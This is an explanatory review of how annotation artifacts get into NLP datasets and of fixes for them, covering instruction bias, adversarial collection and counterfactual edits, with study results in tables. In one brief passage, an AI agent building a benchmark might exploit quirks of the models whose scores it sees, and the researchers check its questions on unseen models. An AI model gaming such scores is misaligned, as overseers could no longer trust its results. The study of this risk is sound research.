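MC-TACO is a dataset of questions about time. The instructions for writing its questions on how long events last gave three examples, about playing basketball, doing homework and getting a visa, which all began with "how long did". In the finished dataset, 87.6% of these questions begin with "how long" and an auxiliary verb, although writers could have used other wordings, such as "what is the duration of". In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) call this instruction bias, in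 which annotators pick up patterns from the examples in their instructions and repeat them in the data.

They examined 14 datasets whose instructions contained between 6 and 19 examples. For each dataset, they read the examples, looked for recurring patterns of at least two words, merged similar ones and called the most frequent one the dominant pattern. They then searched the dataset itself for that pattern and close variants. Here are some of the results:

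| Dataset | Dominant pattern | Instruction examples | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (duration) | "How long" + auxiliary verb | 100% | none | 87.6% |
| DROP | "How many" + field goals, yards, points or touchdowns | 70.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| CosmosQA | "What" + auxiliary verb | 87.5% | 45.1% | 38.4% |
| MultiRC | "What" + auxiliary verb | 14.3% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
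| ROPES | "Which" + auxiliary verb | 42.9% | 74.1% | 20.7% |
| Average, all datasets | | 72.7% | 59% | 62% |

On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples shared the dominant pattern, which recurred in about 60% of the collected items. These averages count MC-TACO five times, once for each question type, and each type had only two or three instruction examples, all with the same pattern. Counting MC-TACO once lowers the averages to about 65% for instruction examples and about 56% for test sets.

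Some of the patterns are also too general to prove much about the effect of the instructions, since many English questions begin with "what is" or "what did" anyway. In MultiRC, only one of the seven instruction examples had the dominant pattern, so that example can hardly explain why 38% of the training questions have it. "How many field goals" is much more specific, but it requires a passage about American football, so the choice of passages must have contributed as well.

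A small experiment gives more direct evidence. Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language processing to write five questions for each of two tasks, using instructions with and without examples:

| Task | Dominant pattern, no examples | Dominant pattern, with examples | Different patterns, no examples | Different patterns, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (duration) | 38% | 68% | 10 | 4 |
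| Quoref | 8% | 32% | 9 | 5 |

The effect is large, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only ten participants. Part of a pattern can also come from the task itself. "How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, and more than a third of the questions used it without any prompting, whereas "What is the name" was rare until people saw it in the examples.

Instruction bias differs from the artifacts in SNLI, where a word like "nobody" gives away the label. The pattern "what is the name" reveals only that the answer is a name, and the passage may contain several. The main harm is that the dataset covers a narrower range of questions than the task it is meant to represent. Quoref, for example, is supposed to test whether a model can work out who or what an expression refers to, which involves much more than finding names. The study doesn't show how often instruction examples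 create patterns that give away labels, because most of its 14 datasets consist of questions and answers and none is a natural language inference dataset.

### Models trained on the patterns

Parmar and colleagues then tested whether models can handle questions without the dominant pattern. They split seven datasets into questions with and without the pattern, and trained models on either the questions with it or all the questions. They used two sizes of T5, an older text-generating model, on six of the datasets and a specialised model on DROP. The table gives F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers. The T5 rows are averages across the six datasets.

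| Model | Trained on | Test questions with the pattern | Other test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | Pattern questions only | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| T5-base | All questions | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| T5-large | Pattern questions only | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| T5-large | All questions | 54.8 | 53.4 |
| DROP model | Pattern questions only | 75.7 | 31.8 |
| DROP model | All questions | 76.0 | 78.9 |

Models trained only on pattern questions did worse on the others, with the largest gap on DROP. This is not very surprising, since a model trained only on questions about counting touchdowns, for example, gets no training on other kinds. The gap on DROP disappeared when the model was trained on all the questions.

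The results after training on all the questions matter more in practice, because that is how people use these datasets. The paper puts the average gap at 7.1% for the smaller models and 2.6% for T5-large, relative to the score on pattern questions, and concludes that instruction bias makes models look better than they are. That may be so, but the pattern questions may also be easier. The paper also finds that larger models are less sensitive to the bias. This holds for T5 but not for BART, another model of the same period, which had a gap of about 10% in both sizes.

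### Habits of individual annotators

Even with perfect instructions, writers would differ. Geva, Goldberg and Berant's *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examines MNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few people wrote most of the questions in the latter two, and a single annotator produced 24% of OpenBookQA.

The researchers first added a code to each example that identified its writer. This raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that difference could be due to chance. Knowing who wrote a question should not help answer it, so the model must have learned something about the writers.

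They then tested BERT on examples from annotators who had contributed nothing to its training data. For each dataset, they formed five groups of five less productive annotators, held out each group's examples in turn and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups, though each test set had only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

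Geva and colleagues tested whether some annotators just write harder questions. They moved between 10% and 30% of a prolific annotator's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on that annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions were not hard in themselves. However, the gain may come partly from shared subject matter and not only from style.

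Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test sets. *Adversarial NLI* did this for part of its test set. BERT trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored 19.8% on the whole test set and 19.9% on examples by writers with no examples in the training data. After training on the new dataset as well, it scored 50.5% and 46.3%. The new writers' examples were no harder before this additional training, so about four points of the improvement on the whole test set seem to come from training on examples by some of the same writers.

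Having different people write the test set reveals the bias but leaves it in the training data. The usual suggestion for reducing it there is to hire more annotators. Under the biased-sampling model of Gardner and colleagues, this cancels out only habits that differ from person to person. Suppose half the writers put 70% of their uses of a word in contradictions and the other half put 30% there. If both groups use the word equally often, the combined share is 50%, and the word no longer predicts the label. If all the writers put 70% there, the share stays at 70% however many there are.

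MNLI had 380 annotators, and adding some of an annotator's examples to the training set barely changed BERT's accuracy on the rest of that annotator's examples. But the annotators shared a habit of negating a sentence to contradict it, and hiring more annotators does not remove a shared habit.

### Changing what annotators write

When annotators share a habit, the task itself should change. The instructions can, for example, forbid words that give away the label. *OCNLI* (2020), a Chinese inference dataset written by 145 students, limited negation words in contradictions. It also required three hypotheses for each label instead of one, so that annotators could use the easiest idea only once.

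General warnings seem less effective. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) regularly told their 19 professional annotators to avoid systematic patterns, such as making entailed sentences shorter than contradictions. Their baseline dataset, which otherwise followed MNLI's procedure, still had many artifacts. "Never" occurred in 255 hypotheses, of which 231 were contradictions, and a hypothesis-only model reached 57.9% accuracy, compared with 56.8% and 63.7% on two MNLI samples of the same size.

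Varying the instruction examples might help more. Parmar and colleagues suggest rephrasing the examples by machine, or keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each annotator a different random selection. They did not test either idea. Their survey suggests that leaving examples out also increases variety, but they counted patterns and did not measure whether the questions still tested the right skill. Giving more examples is unlikely to be enough on its own, since the five datasets in which the pattern was more common in the training data than in the instructions had 7 to 18 examples each.

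Some standard advice may reduce variety. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) reviews how annotation tasks can trigger cognitive biases, such as giving information too much weight because of when it arrives. Among other measures, it recommends detailed guidelines, training sessions and discussions to align annotators' interpretations. This makes sense when annotators label existing text, but when they write the text themselves, the same measures may give them more shared habits, which averaging across annotators cannot remove.

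Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting writers with images instead of text, or with randomly chosen words that they have to use. WinoGrande's writers had to use such words, but 63% of its pronoun puzzles still contain "the" after "because", "so", "while", "since" or "but", compared with 74% of the instruction examples. Some of that is probably because the puzzles tend to need a clause that gives a reason or a contrast. Images would stop writers from copying the wording of a caption, but they would not help with artifacts that come from the choice of photos, as SNLI's "cat" probably does.

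Bowman and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of writing tasks. They collected 8,500 inference examples with each of five protocols and trained a RoBERTa model on each set. They measured each model's accuracy on new examples from the same protocol, with and without the premise. They also fine-tuned the models on the eight language tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark to test whether training on the inference data helped with other tasks.

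| Protocol | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write three hypotheses for a sentence (baseline) | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 |
| Write three hypotheses for a whole paragraph | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 |
| Edit three copies of the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 |
| Edit three copies of a similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 |
| Write hypotheses that fit the premise but not a similar sentence | 56.9% (two labels) | 91.6% (two labels) | 69.2 |
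| No inference data | | | 67.3 |

Editing the premise worked best against artifacts. The hypothesis-only model scored about seven points above chance, and the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. The word most closely tied to a label was now "years", with 56% of its uses in neutral hypotheses. Accuracy with both sentences fell by only two points, so careless labeling alone does not explain the lower hypothesis-only score. Annotators took three to four minutes per prompt, about as long as before.

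But all four alternatives gave worse SuperGLUE results than the baseline, and the same was true with a different model, XLNet. Bowman and colleagues conclude that an open-ended task encourages creativity useful for training, and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect.

This conclusion applies to training that prepares a model for other tasks, which was the purpose of the study. SuperGLUE was not designed to penalize the shortcuts found in MNLI, so the scores don't show whether a model trained on the edited examples relies less on words like "never". On inference examples written by experts, the baseline model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the right answers, while models trained on the paragraph and editing data, which had fewer artifacts, reached only 0.32 to 0.36.

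### Feedback during the work

Feedback can target habits that nobody foresaw when writing the instructions. *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (2023) describes an interface that rates each new example in traffic-light colours while the annotator is still working on it. At first, this raised the time needed for a high-quality example by 25% and the effort by 60%, because annotators had to correct what the system flagged. Automatic corrections raised effort by another 5% and frustration by 89%, since users did not fully trust the suggestions without the visual feedback. These figures do not measure how much the feedback reduces artifacts.

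Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, compared slower kinds of feedback in a randomised trial. Crowd workers wrote multiple-choice questions about a passage, with four possible answers each, under one of four protocols:

- The baseline group only wrote questions.
- The justification group also explained the reasoning that each question required.
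- The expert group completed a tutorial and then three small rounds of writing. After each round, experts graded the questions, sent feedback and let the best 80% of the writers continue.
- The crowd group had the same tutorial and rounds, but fellow workers took over the grading after the first round.

Each protocol produced about 1,500 questions. To look for artifacts, the researchers gave RoBERTa the passage and the four answers but not the question. Guessing would yield 25% accuracy. They also compared people with a RoBERTa model given all three parts, using only questions on which all the human checkers agreed.

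| Protocol | Accuracy without the question | Lead of people over RoBERTa (points) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.9% | 7.0 | $1.75 |
| Justification | 57.9% | 5.5 | $2.00 |
| Crowd feedback | 57.7% | 9.7 | $5.00 |
| Expert feedback | 52.0% | 13.9 | $3.76 |

Expert feedback gave the best results on both measures. Crowd feedback cost more and achieved less, probably because the workers' grades were less reliable. Experts had an agreement score of 0.65 and workers 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts graded only the first round of the crowd group's questions, and most of the increase in difficulty came between that round and the second.

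Asking for justifications did not make the questions harder. In a sample of 100 justifications, about half were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were empty phrases about needing to read the passage. Oddly, accuracy without the question still fell by 12 points in this group. Chance differences between small groups of writers may explain the drop. If so, the advantage of expert feedback is also somewhat less certain.

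The trial cannot separate the effect of teaching from that of selection. Only 20% of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round, so the experts may have improved people's writing or just found those who already wrote well. Strict selection also leaves fewer writers, which makes their individual habits more of a concern. Answer length remained a cue under every protocol. Correct answers tended to be longer than wrong ones, and choosing by length alone gave 34.3% accuracy in the expert group, almost the same as in the baseline group (34.2%).

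The better questions did not make better training data, as RoBERTa did about equally well whichever of the four sets it trained on. Nangia and colleagues note, however, that 1,500 questions may be too few to reveal a difference. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) reports a similar result for natural language inference. Linguists studied the examples as they came in and added constraints to the task whenever gaps or biases appeared. The resulting data was more reliably challenging than the baseline data, but models trained on it did no better outside their own dataset. Letting annotators talk to the linguists in a chatroom had no measurable effect.

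### Writing examples that fool a model

In adversarial data collection, a model provides the feedback. Annotators see the model's prediction for each example they write, and earn a bonus if the prediction is wrong and other people confirm the intended answer. If the model relies on "never" to identify contradictions, it will correctly label a contradiction containing that word, and the annotator will earn no bonus. Annotators therefore have a reason to write contradictions in other ways, even if nobody knows in advance which cues the model uses.

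*Adversarial NLI* applied this in three rounds. A writer received a passage and a label and tried to write a hypothesis that the model would misjudge, with up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new examples, including those that had failed to fool the old one, and began the next round. The share of examples that fooled the model and passed the human check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second. It was 8.6% in the third, which added new kinds of text.

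Training on the collected data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a new test set of the same kind from 31.1% to 53.7%, and hardly changed its scores on SNLI and MNLI. But the data still contained artifacts. When Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on it together with SNLI and MNLI, the model scored 61.5% on the adversarial validation set when given both the premise and the hypothesis, and 53.2% when given the hypothesis alone.

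Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, asked whether adversarial examples also help on other tests. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All of them worked with the same pool of Wikipedia passages. From the BERT group, the researchers built one training set out of questions that had fooled the model and another out of random questions, whether or not they had fooled it. A third set of equal size, 11,300 questions, came from the ordinary group. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set:

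| Test set | Ordinary questions | Adversarial group, random | Adversarial group, fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP (also adversarial) | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 41.3% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| NewsQA (news) | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| SearchQA (quiz questions) | 24.9% | 17.0% | 15.3% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 66.4% | 65.4% | 60.0% |

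Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests and usually worsened them on the rest. For BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets. This is probably because the adversarial group moved towards questions that were difficult for the model. BERT was apparently good at finding people and dates, so the group asked fewer "who" and "when" questions and more that involved numbers. A model trained on this data therefore sees fewer examples of common questions.

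On most tests, training on the questions that had fooled BERT gave worse results than training on a random selection of questions from the same writers. Filtering for difficulty has a similar weakness, because a question with unclear wording or a wrong answer key also counts as fooling the model. The researchers had other workers check only about 20% of the questions, so some of these flawed ones probably remained. It seems better to also keep the questions that failed to fool the model, as *Adversarial NLI* did.

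A few rounds may also be too few. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on a deliberately small problem. Workers wrote hypotheses, each labelled as entailed or not, about ten paragraphs. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed a human check. For the main test, experts wrote 1,000 examples about the same paragraphs without a model.

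Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but adding more after that helped little. By the end, the model trained on data from the constantly updated setting reached 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The advantage was smaller but still present for ALBERT, which was not used to collect the data (85.8% against 83.1%). Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

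Wallace and colleagues also report fewer artifacts in the updated setting. A hypothesis-only model scored 75.4% on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the updated data. Part of this difference comes from the mix of labels, since always choosing the more common label would give about 58.5% on the ordinary data and 54.6% on the updated data. The model beat these baselines by 17 and 15 points. With some 700 hypotheses about each paragraph, it could also learn facts about Michael Faraday or yellow fever from the training examples, rather than patterns in how people write. The evidence on word overlap is easier to interpret. Among hypotheses that shared over 90% of their words with the premise, 54.2% were entailments in the ordinary data and 47.3% in the updated data.

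These improvements did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On MNLI and HANS (the template-based overlap test), models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from. The study therefore supports using long adversarial collection to cover a chosen set of texts thoroughly, but not to fix shortcuts in general.

Language models can now take the annotator's place in this procedure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an AI agent that builds a whole benchmark, using other models' scores to judge whether its questions are hard enough. The researchers compare four levels of human guidance. In the first three, the agent works alone, receives one sentence about what to test, or receives a detailed specification and a selected list of source material. In the fourth, a person also reviews its results during the run and tells it what to do next. Because the agent could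 learn to exploit quirks of the models whose scores it sees, the researchers also test the questions on models whose scores it never sees.

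## Editing examples so that the label changes

Developers can also repair a dataset by editing its examples. For example, a film review might describe "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and give 3 stars out of 10. If an editor replaces "worst" with "wildest" and the 3 with an 8, the review becomes positive. The words "sports movie" now occur once with each label, so a model trained on both versions can't use them to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

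The same method works on sentence pairs. Suppose the premise describes a young man laughing in front of a grill, and the hypothesis is "A man is outside". The label is entailment, which a model could often guess from "is outside" alone, because 79% of the phrase's uses in SNLI are in entailment pairs by Román Jaimes's count. If an editor changes the grill to a chair, the man could be indoors or outdoors, so the label becomes neutral even though the hypothesis hasn't changed.

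A counterfactual edit is a small change to an example that changes its correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava instead tested BERT and RoBERTa with edits that removed the suspected shortcut feature but kept the label.

### Edits by people

Both examples come from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019). The researchers gave each of 2,500 IMDb reviews to two crowd workers, who had to revise it so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent and change nothing else. They read every revision and rejected about 2%. Workers also wrote four new versions of each of 2,500 SNLI pairs. For each of the two other labels, they wrote one version with an edited hypothesis and one with an edited premise. Three other workers checked every label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. A revision cost $0.65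 and took four to five minutes.

The table compares two training sets of 3,400 reviews each, using BERT and a support vector machine (SVM) that only weighs individual words. One set contains only original reviews. The other contains half as many originals, each with its edited version. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Training reviews | IMDb, original | IMDb, edited | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
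|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| SVM | Originals and edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT | Originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT | Originals and edits | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The gains of 2 to 6 points on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, which came with a drop of less than 2 points on ordinary IMDb reviews, are more convincing than the large gains on edited reviews. The same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits, and they left traces that let BERT tell edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time.

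Edited examples alone make a poor training set. An SVM trained on 1,700 edited reviews scored 91.2% on other edited reviews but only 58.3% on originals. In the original data, for example, the word "horror" correlates with negative reviews. Editors made those reviews positive but left "horror" in place, so in the edited data it correlates with positive ones. The two correlations cancel only when a model is trained on both versions.

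BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI sentence pairs labeled 77.8% of SNLI's test pairs correctly and 55.4% of the edited ones. When trained on a set of the same size that included edited pairs, it scored 73.5% and 67.1%, respectively. Training on all 500,000 ordinary pairs raised its accuracy on edited pairs to only 64.3%. The edits also weakened the clues to the label in the hypotheses. A model given only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on the ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the mixture.

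### How often the label should change

Gardner and colleagues worked out what edits do to the link between a single feature and the label. They assume two labels and use two probabilities, both for edited examples that contain the feature. The edit sensitivity, s, is the probability that the edit changed the label. The other, e, is the probability that the edit introduced the feature. Let q be the share of one label among the feature's uses before editing, and p the share afterwards. If everything is independent of everything else, their result can be rearranged as

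p − ½ = (q − ½) × (1 − e) × (1 − 2s)

The paper's proposition is that the bias disappears only if one of the three factors is zero, which happens when the data had no bias to begin with (q = ½), every feature in the edited text is new (e = 1), or edits change the label half the time (s = ½). The first case needs no repair, and the second makes no sense for language because the edited texts would keep none of the original's words. Removing bias from language data therefore requires edits that change the label half the time.

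Suppose "outside" occurs in 100 examples, 80 of them entailments, and editors leave the word in place. If they change every label, 20 of the edited examples are entailments, so the bias is reversed, not removed. If they change half the labels in each group, 40 of the 80 entailments remain and 10 of the other 20 examples become entailments, for a total of 50 entailments out of 100.

The proposition describes only the edited examples, so it doesn't count against Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, whose workers changed every label. If the 100 originals are combined with the 100 edits that changed every label, 100 of the 200 examples are entailments. Always changing the label is therefore fine for a feature that editors leave unchanged, as long as the originals stay in the training set. A sensitivity of one half is the target for edits used without their originals.

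Gardner and colleagues checked the proposition on edits from two of the contrast sets that experts had written as tests. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a paragraph, the median edit sensitivity of a word was 0.43. Many words in the original questions were significantly associated with the answer "yes", and after editing almost none were. In IMDb, every edit reversed the label, so the sensitivity was 1.00, and the spread of the word statistics looked much the same before and after. The formula predicts this, because a reversed bias is as large as the original one. However, two datasets are weak evidence, and these two differ in many other ways.

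The main weakness is the independence assumptions. Gardner and colleagues call them very strong and say that edits by people can't realistically meet them, so they offer the result as a guideline that editors should change the label about half the time, whichever words they edit, and keep checking the statistics. An editor who adds "not" whenever a contradiction is needed will create a new artifact, whatever the overall share of changed labels.

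Edited pairs are also useful for a reason unrelated to balance. An ordinary dataset hardly ever contains two texts that differ in only one word, so a model can fit it with a rule that ignores such differences. That rule can't fit edited pairs, because the two texts have different labels.

### Edits that miss part of the evidence

Training on edited sentence pairs mostly did not produce the promised robustness. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, and on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The edited set gave no better results on MNLI, which covers many more kinds of text. It did give better results than the 1,700 originals it was built from, so the edits helped, but new examples would have helped as much. On a test that adds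 the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the model trained on the edited set did worse than models trained on either of the other sets.

One reason may be that the edited set is less varied. It contains 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because an edit repeats most of its original. If an edit takes a worker as long to write as a new example, as Bowman and colleagues found, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data. Huang and colleagues still recommend edits for test sets.

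Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, offer a deeper explanation. The method treats whatever the editor leaves unchanged as irrelevant, including a lot of good evidence. In one example, the premise mentions a lady's two children eating pizza, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" to get a contradiction. The word "two" now occurs with both labels, just as "sports movie" did. But "two" matters, because "three children" would also have contradicted the premise.

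Joshi and He prove a version of this for a linear classifier in a simplified setting, where genuine and spurious features are equally informative in the training data. Let a be the share of the genuine evidence that edits change. They state that if a is below about 0.77, the edits leave the classifier further from the ideal one than no edits at all. The exact threshold is doubtful, because under their stated assumptions the squared error is 1/6 without edits and (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) with them, and these are equal at a = 0.5. On either figure, edits that change less than half of the genuine evidence make the classifier worse.

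To test this on real data, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type. A baseline used 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on test pairs made with each type of edit:

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
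| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models did well on the type of edit they had trained on and often did worse than the baseline on the others. But on BoolQ, training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on replaced phrases gave better results, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with several of the others.

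With the number of examples held constant, mixing more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI. But as more edits were collected from the same workers, the edited SNLI data was better than ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples, and worse beyond that. The benefit also disappeared with a better model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edits and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% with ordinary pairs.

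The edits even strengthened two of SNLI's best-known artifacts. The share of contradictions rose among hypotheses with a negation word, and the share of entailments rose among pairs with high word overlap. This is the failure of independence that Gardner and colleagues worried about. A hypothesis-only test would not have detected the change in the overlap artifact. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with the edits and 63.3% without them.

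The original team defended its method in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), which adds noise to the passages that justify a label. According to Joshi and He, noise in edited passages hurts a model more than noise elsewhere, which suggests that editors find the words that matter. The effect is clearest for simple classifiers. As the noise in those passages rose from 0 to 100%, an SVM's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 79.9% to 75.9%, but BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 76.2% to 79.3%. Joshi and He don't dispute that the edited words are useful, but they object that there are too few kinds of edit.

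The negative results don't cancel the gains on film reviews either. An editor has to change nearly every opinion in a review to reverse its sentiment, so the edits probably cover most of the relevant evidence. By contrast, changing one word is enough to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

### Edits by machine

If people make too few kinds of edit, a language model might make more kinds. Polyjuice (2021) used a fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce edits of different types, and Joshi and He suggested having people label the output of such systems. *AutoCAD* (2022) aimed to generate the edits automatically. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. Its looser rewrites of film reviews improved sentiment classifiers on new kinds of text, in some settings by more than human edits did.

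Adding more machine edits can lower accuracy. In *CREST* (2023), adding checked edits equal to 4% of the IMDb training set improved accuracy on every outside dataset and helped more than human edits. At 85%, accuracy on the outside datasets began to fall.

The pipeline that Román Jaimes published in December 2025 goes after particular artifacts. It has four steps:

1. Rank SNLI's two-word phrases by log-frequency mutual information and sample examples that contain the top 20.
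2. Have GPT-5-mini rewrite each premise, with as few changes as possible, so that the unchanged hypothesis gets a new label. Entailments become contradictions and the reverse, and neutral pairs become one or the other.
3. Show the result to two judges, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and keep it only if both approve.
4. Train further a model that has already learned SNLI, on the edited pairs, their originals and an equal number of random SNLI pairs. Draw new random pairs for each pass over the data.

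One hypothesis in the data is "A tall human standing". The phrase "tall human" occurs 587 times in SNLI, almost always in neutral pairs, because captions rarely mention height. GPT-5-mini edited the premise to describe the man as tall, which changed the label to entailment.

The training mix has 58,524 pairs, of which 14,631 are edits. Consistency, as with contrast sets, requires the right answer on both versions. The model is ELECTRA-Small:

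| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on edited and original pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then edits and their originals | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then the full mix | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The random SNLI pairs keep the model from forgetting the original task. SNLI accuracy was about four points higher with them than without them, and consistency was no lower.

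The rise from 63.5% to 81.0% is much harder to interpret, because the test set comes from the same pipeline as the training data. It consists of 468 SNLI validation pairs with the top ten phrases and 468 edits of those pairs, made by the same generator and checked by the same judges. The model may have learned how GPT-5-mini edits a caption. BERT's near-perfect score on HANS after training on HANS-like pairs is a reason for caution about such results. Román Jaimes reports no results on HANS or on contrast sets written by people.

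A model can also score better by answering "neutral" less often. No edit produces a neutral pair, so only a sixth of the test set and a sixth of the edited half of the training mix are neutral. Román Jaimes considers "nobody is" neutralised because contradictions now make up 50% of its uses, but with three labels, they would make up 33% of the uses of an uninformative phrase. The other 50% are entailments, so a model can still use the phrase to rule out neutral.

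The other half of the training mix is ordinary SNLI data, with all its artifacts. A random sample of that size contains about 95 uses of "nobody is", all in contradictions. The pipeline does not deliberately repair phrases outside the top 20. It also does not check whether the model relied on the chosen phrases, a step that Ravuru and Srivastava include in their pipeline.

### Wrong labels in machine edits

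If an edit fails to change the correct label but the example gets the new label anyway, it teaches the model an error. *Truth or Twist?*, by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), examines how often this happens. They had five open language models use two methods to edit news reports, film-review sentences and SNLI pairs. They then asked 90 native English speakers to label samples of 45 edits, and compared their answers with those of various judge models.

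The human readers judged that only 42% to 73% of the film-review edits had changed the label, depending on the generator and the method. For news topics, the range was 62% to 87%. In one edit meant to turn a baseball report into business news, the pitcher strikes out "14 deals" and ends a losing streak "in the stock market". A judge model accepted it as business news, although it is still plainly about baseball.

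For SNLI, the human figure was 100% for every generator, which is hard to believe for the most difficult of the three tasks. The researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed the readers. Agreement between readers was also only moderate (0.55, where 1 is perfect), so the human labels are an imperfect standard.

Judge models usually missed label changes in news and SNLI, but on film reviews they mostly marked changes that people did not. Llama 3 70B rated 86% of its own film-review edits from one of the methods as changing the label, while people put the figure at 42%. The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the generator and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Even the best judge was off by 22.78 percentage points on average, and the researchers conclude that a fully automatic pipeline is not good enough.

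Román Jaimes's pipeline takes some precautions against this by requiring two judges to agree, and the validation set was checked manually. But one of the judges is the generator, so Gemini is the only independent judge of the generator's mistakes. Both judges are also instructed to treat the new premise as a complete description of the scene, so that anything it doesn't mention is assumed not to exist. Under that rule, a hypothesis about an unmentioned dog is a contradiction, though many readers would call it neutral. Some of the accepted contradictions may therefore be wrong by the ordinary meaning of the label.

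*Truth or Twist?* also trained BERT on 500 originals plus their edits. This usually gave higher accuracy on ordinary test data than training on the 500 originals alone, but some of the gain may come from having more data. On edited news reports with human labels, BERT trained on the originals alone scored 30.7%. The paper gives full results on these reports for one editing method, and adding that method's edits to the training data lowered BERT's score for every combination of generator and judge.

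Two papers from January 2026 instead measure whether an edit changes a classifier's prediction. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), three language models changed the prediction for only 43% to 51% of English inference pairs, compared with 87% to 92% of English texts to be sorted by topic. The study covered six languages and found that flawed edits limited the benefit of training on them. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) let the generator try again after feedback. On SNLI premises, their method changed 44% to 66% of predictions, compared with 17% to 48% for earlier methods. They report that training on the edited examples improved accuracy on both ordinary test data and edits written by people.

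Editing an example until a classifier's prediction changes is risky. If the classifier relies on shortcuts, the quickest way to change its prediction is to trigger one, for example by adding "not" to a sentence without changing its correct label. An editing loop that stops as soon as the prediction changes would accept that edit.

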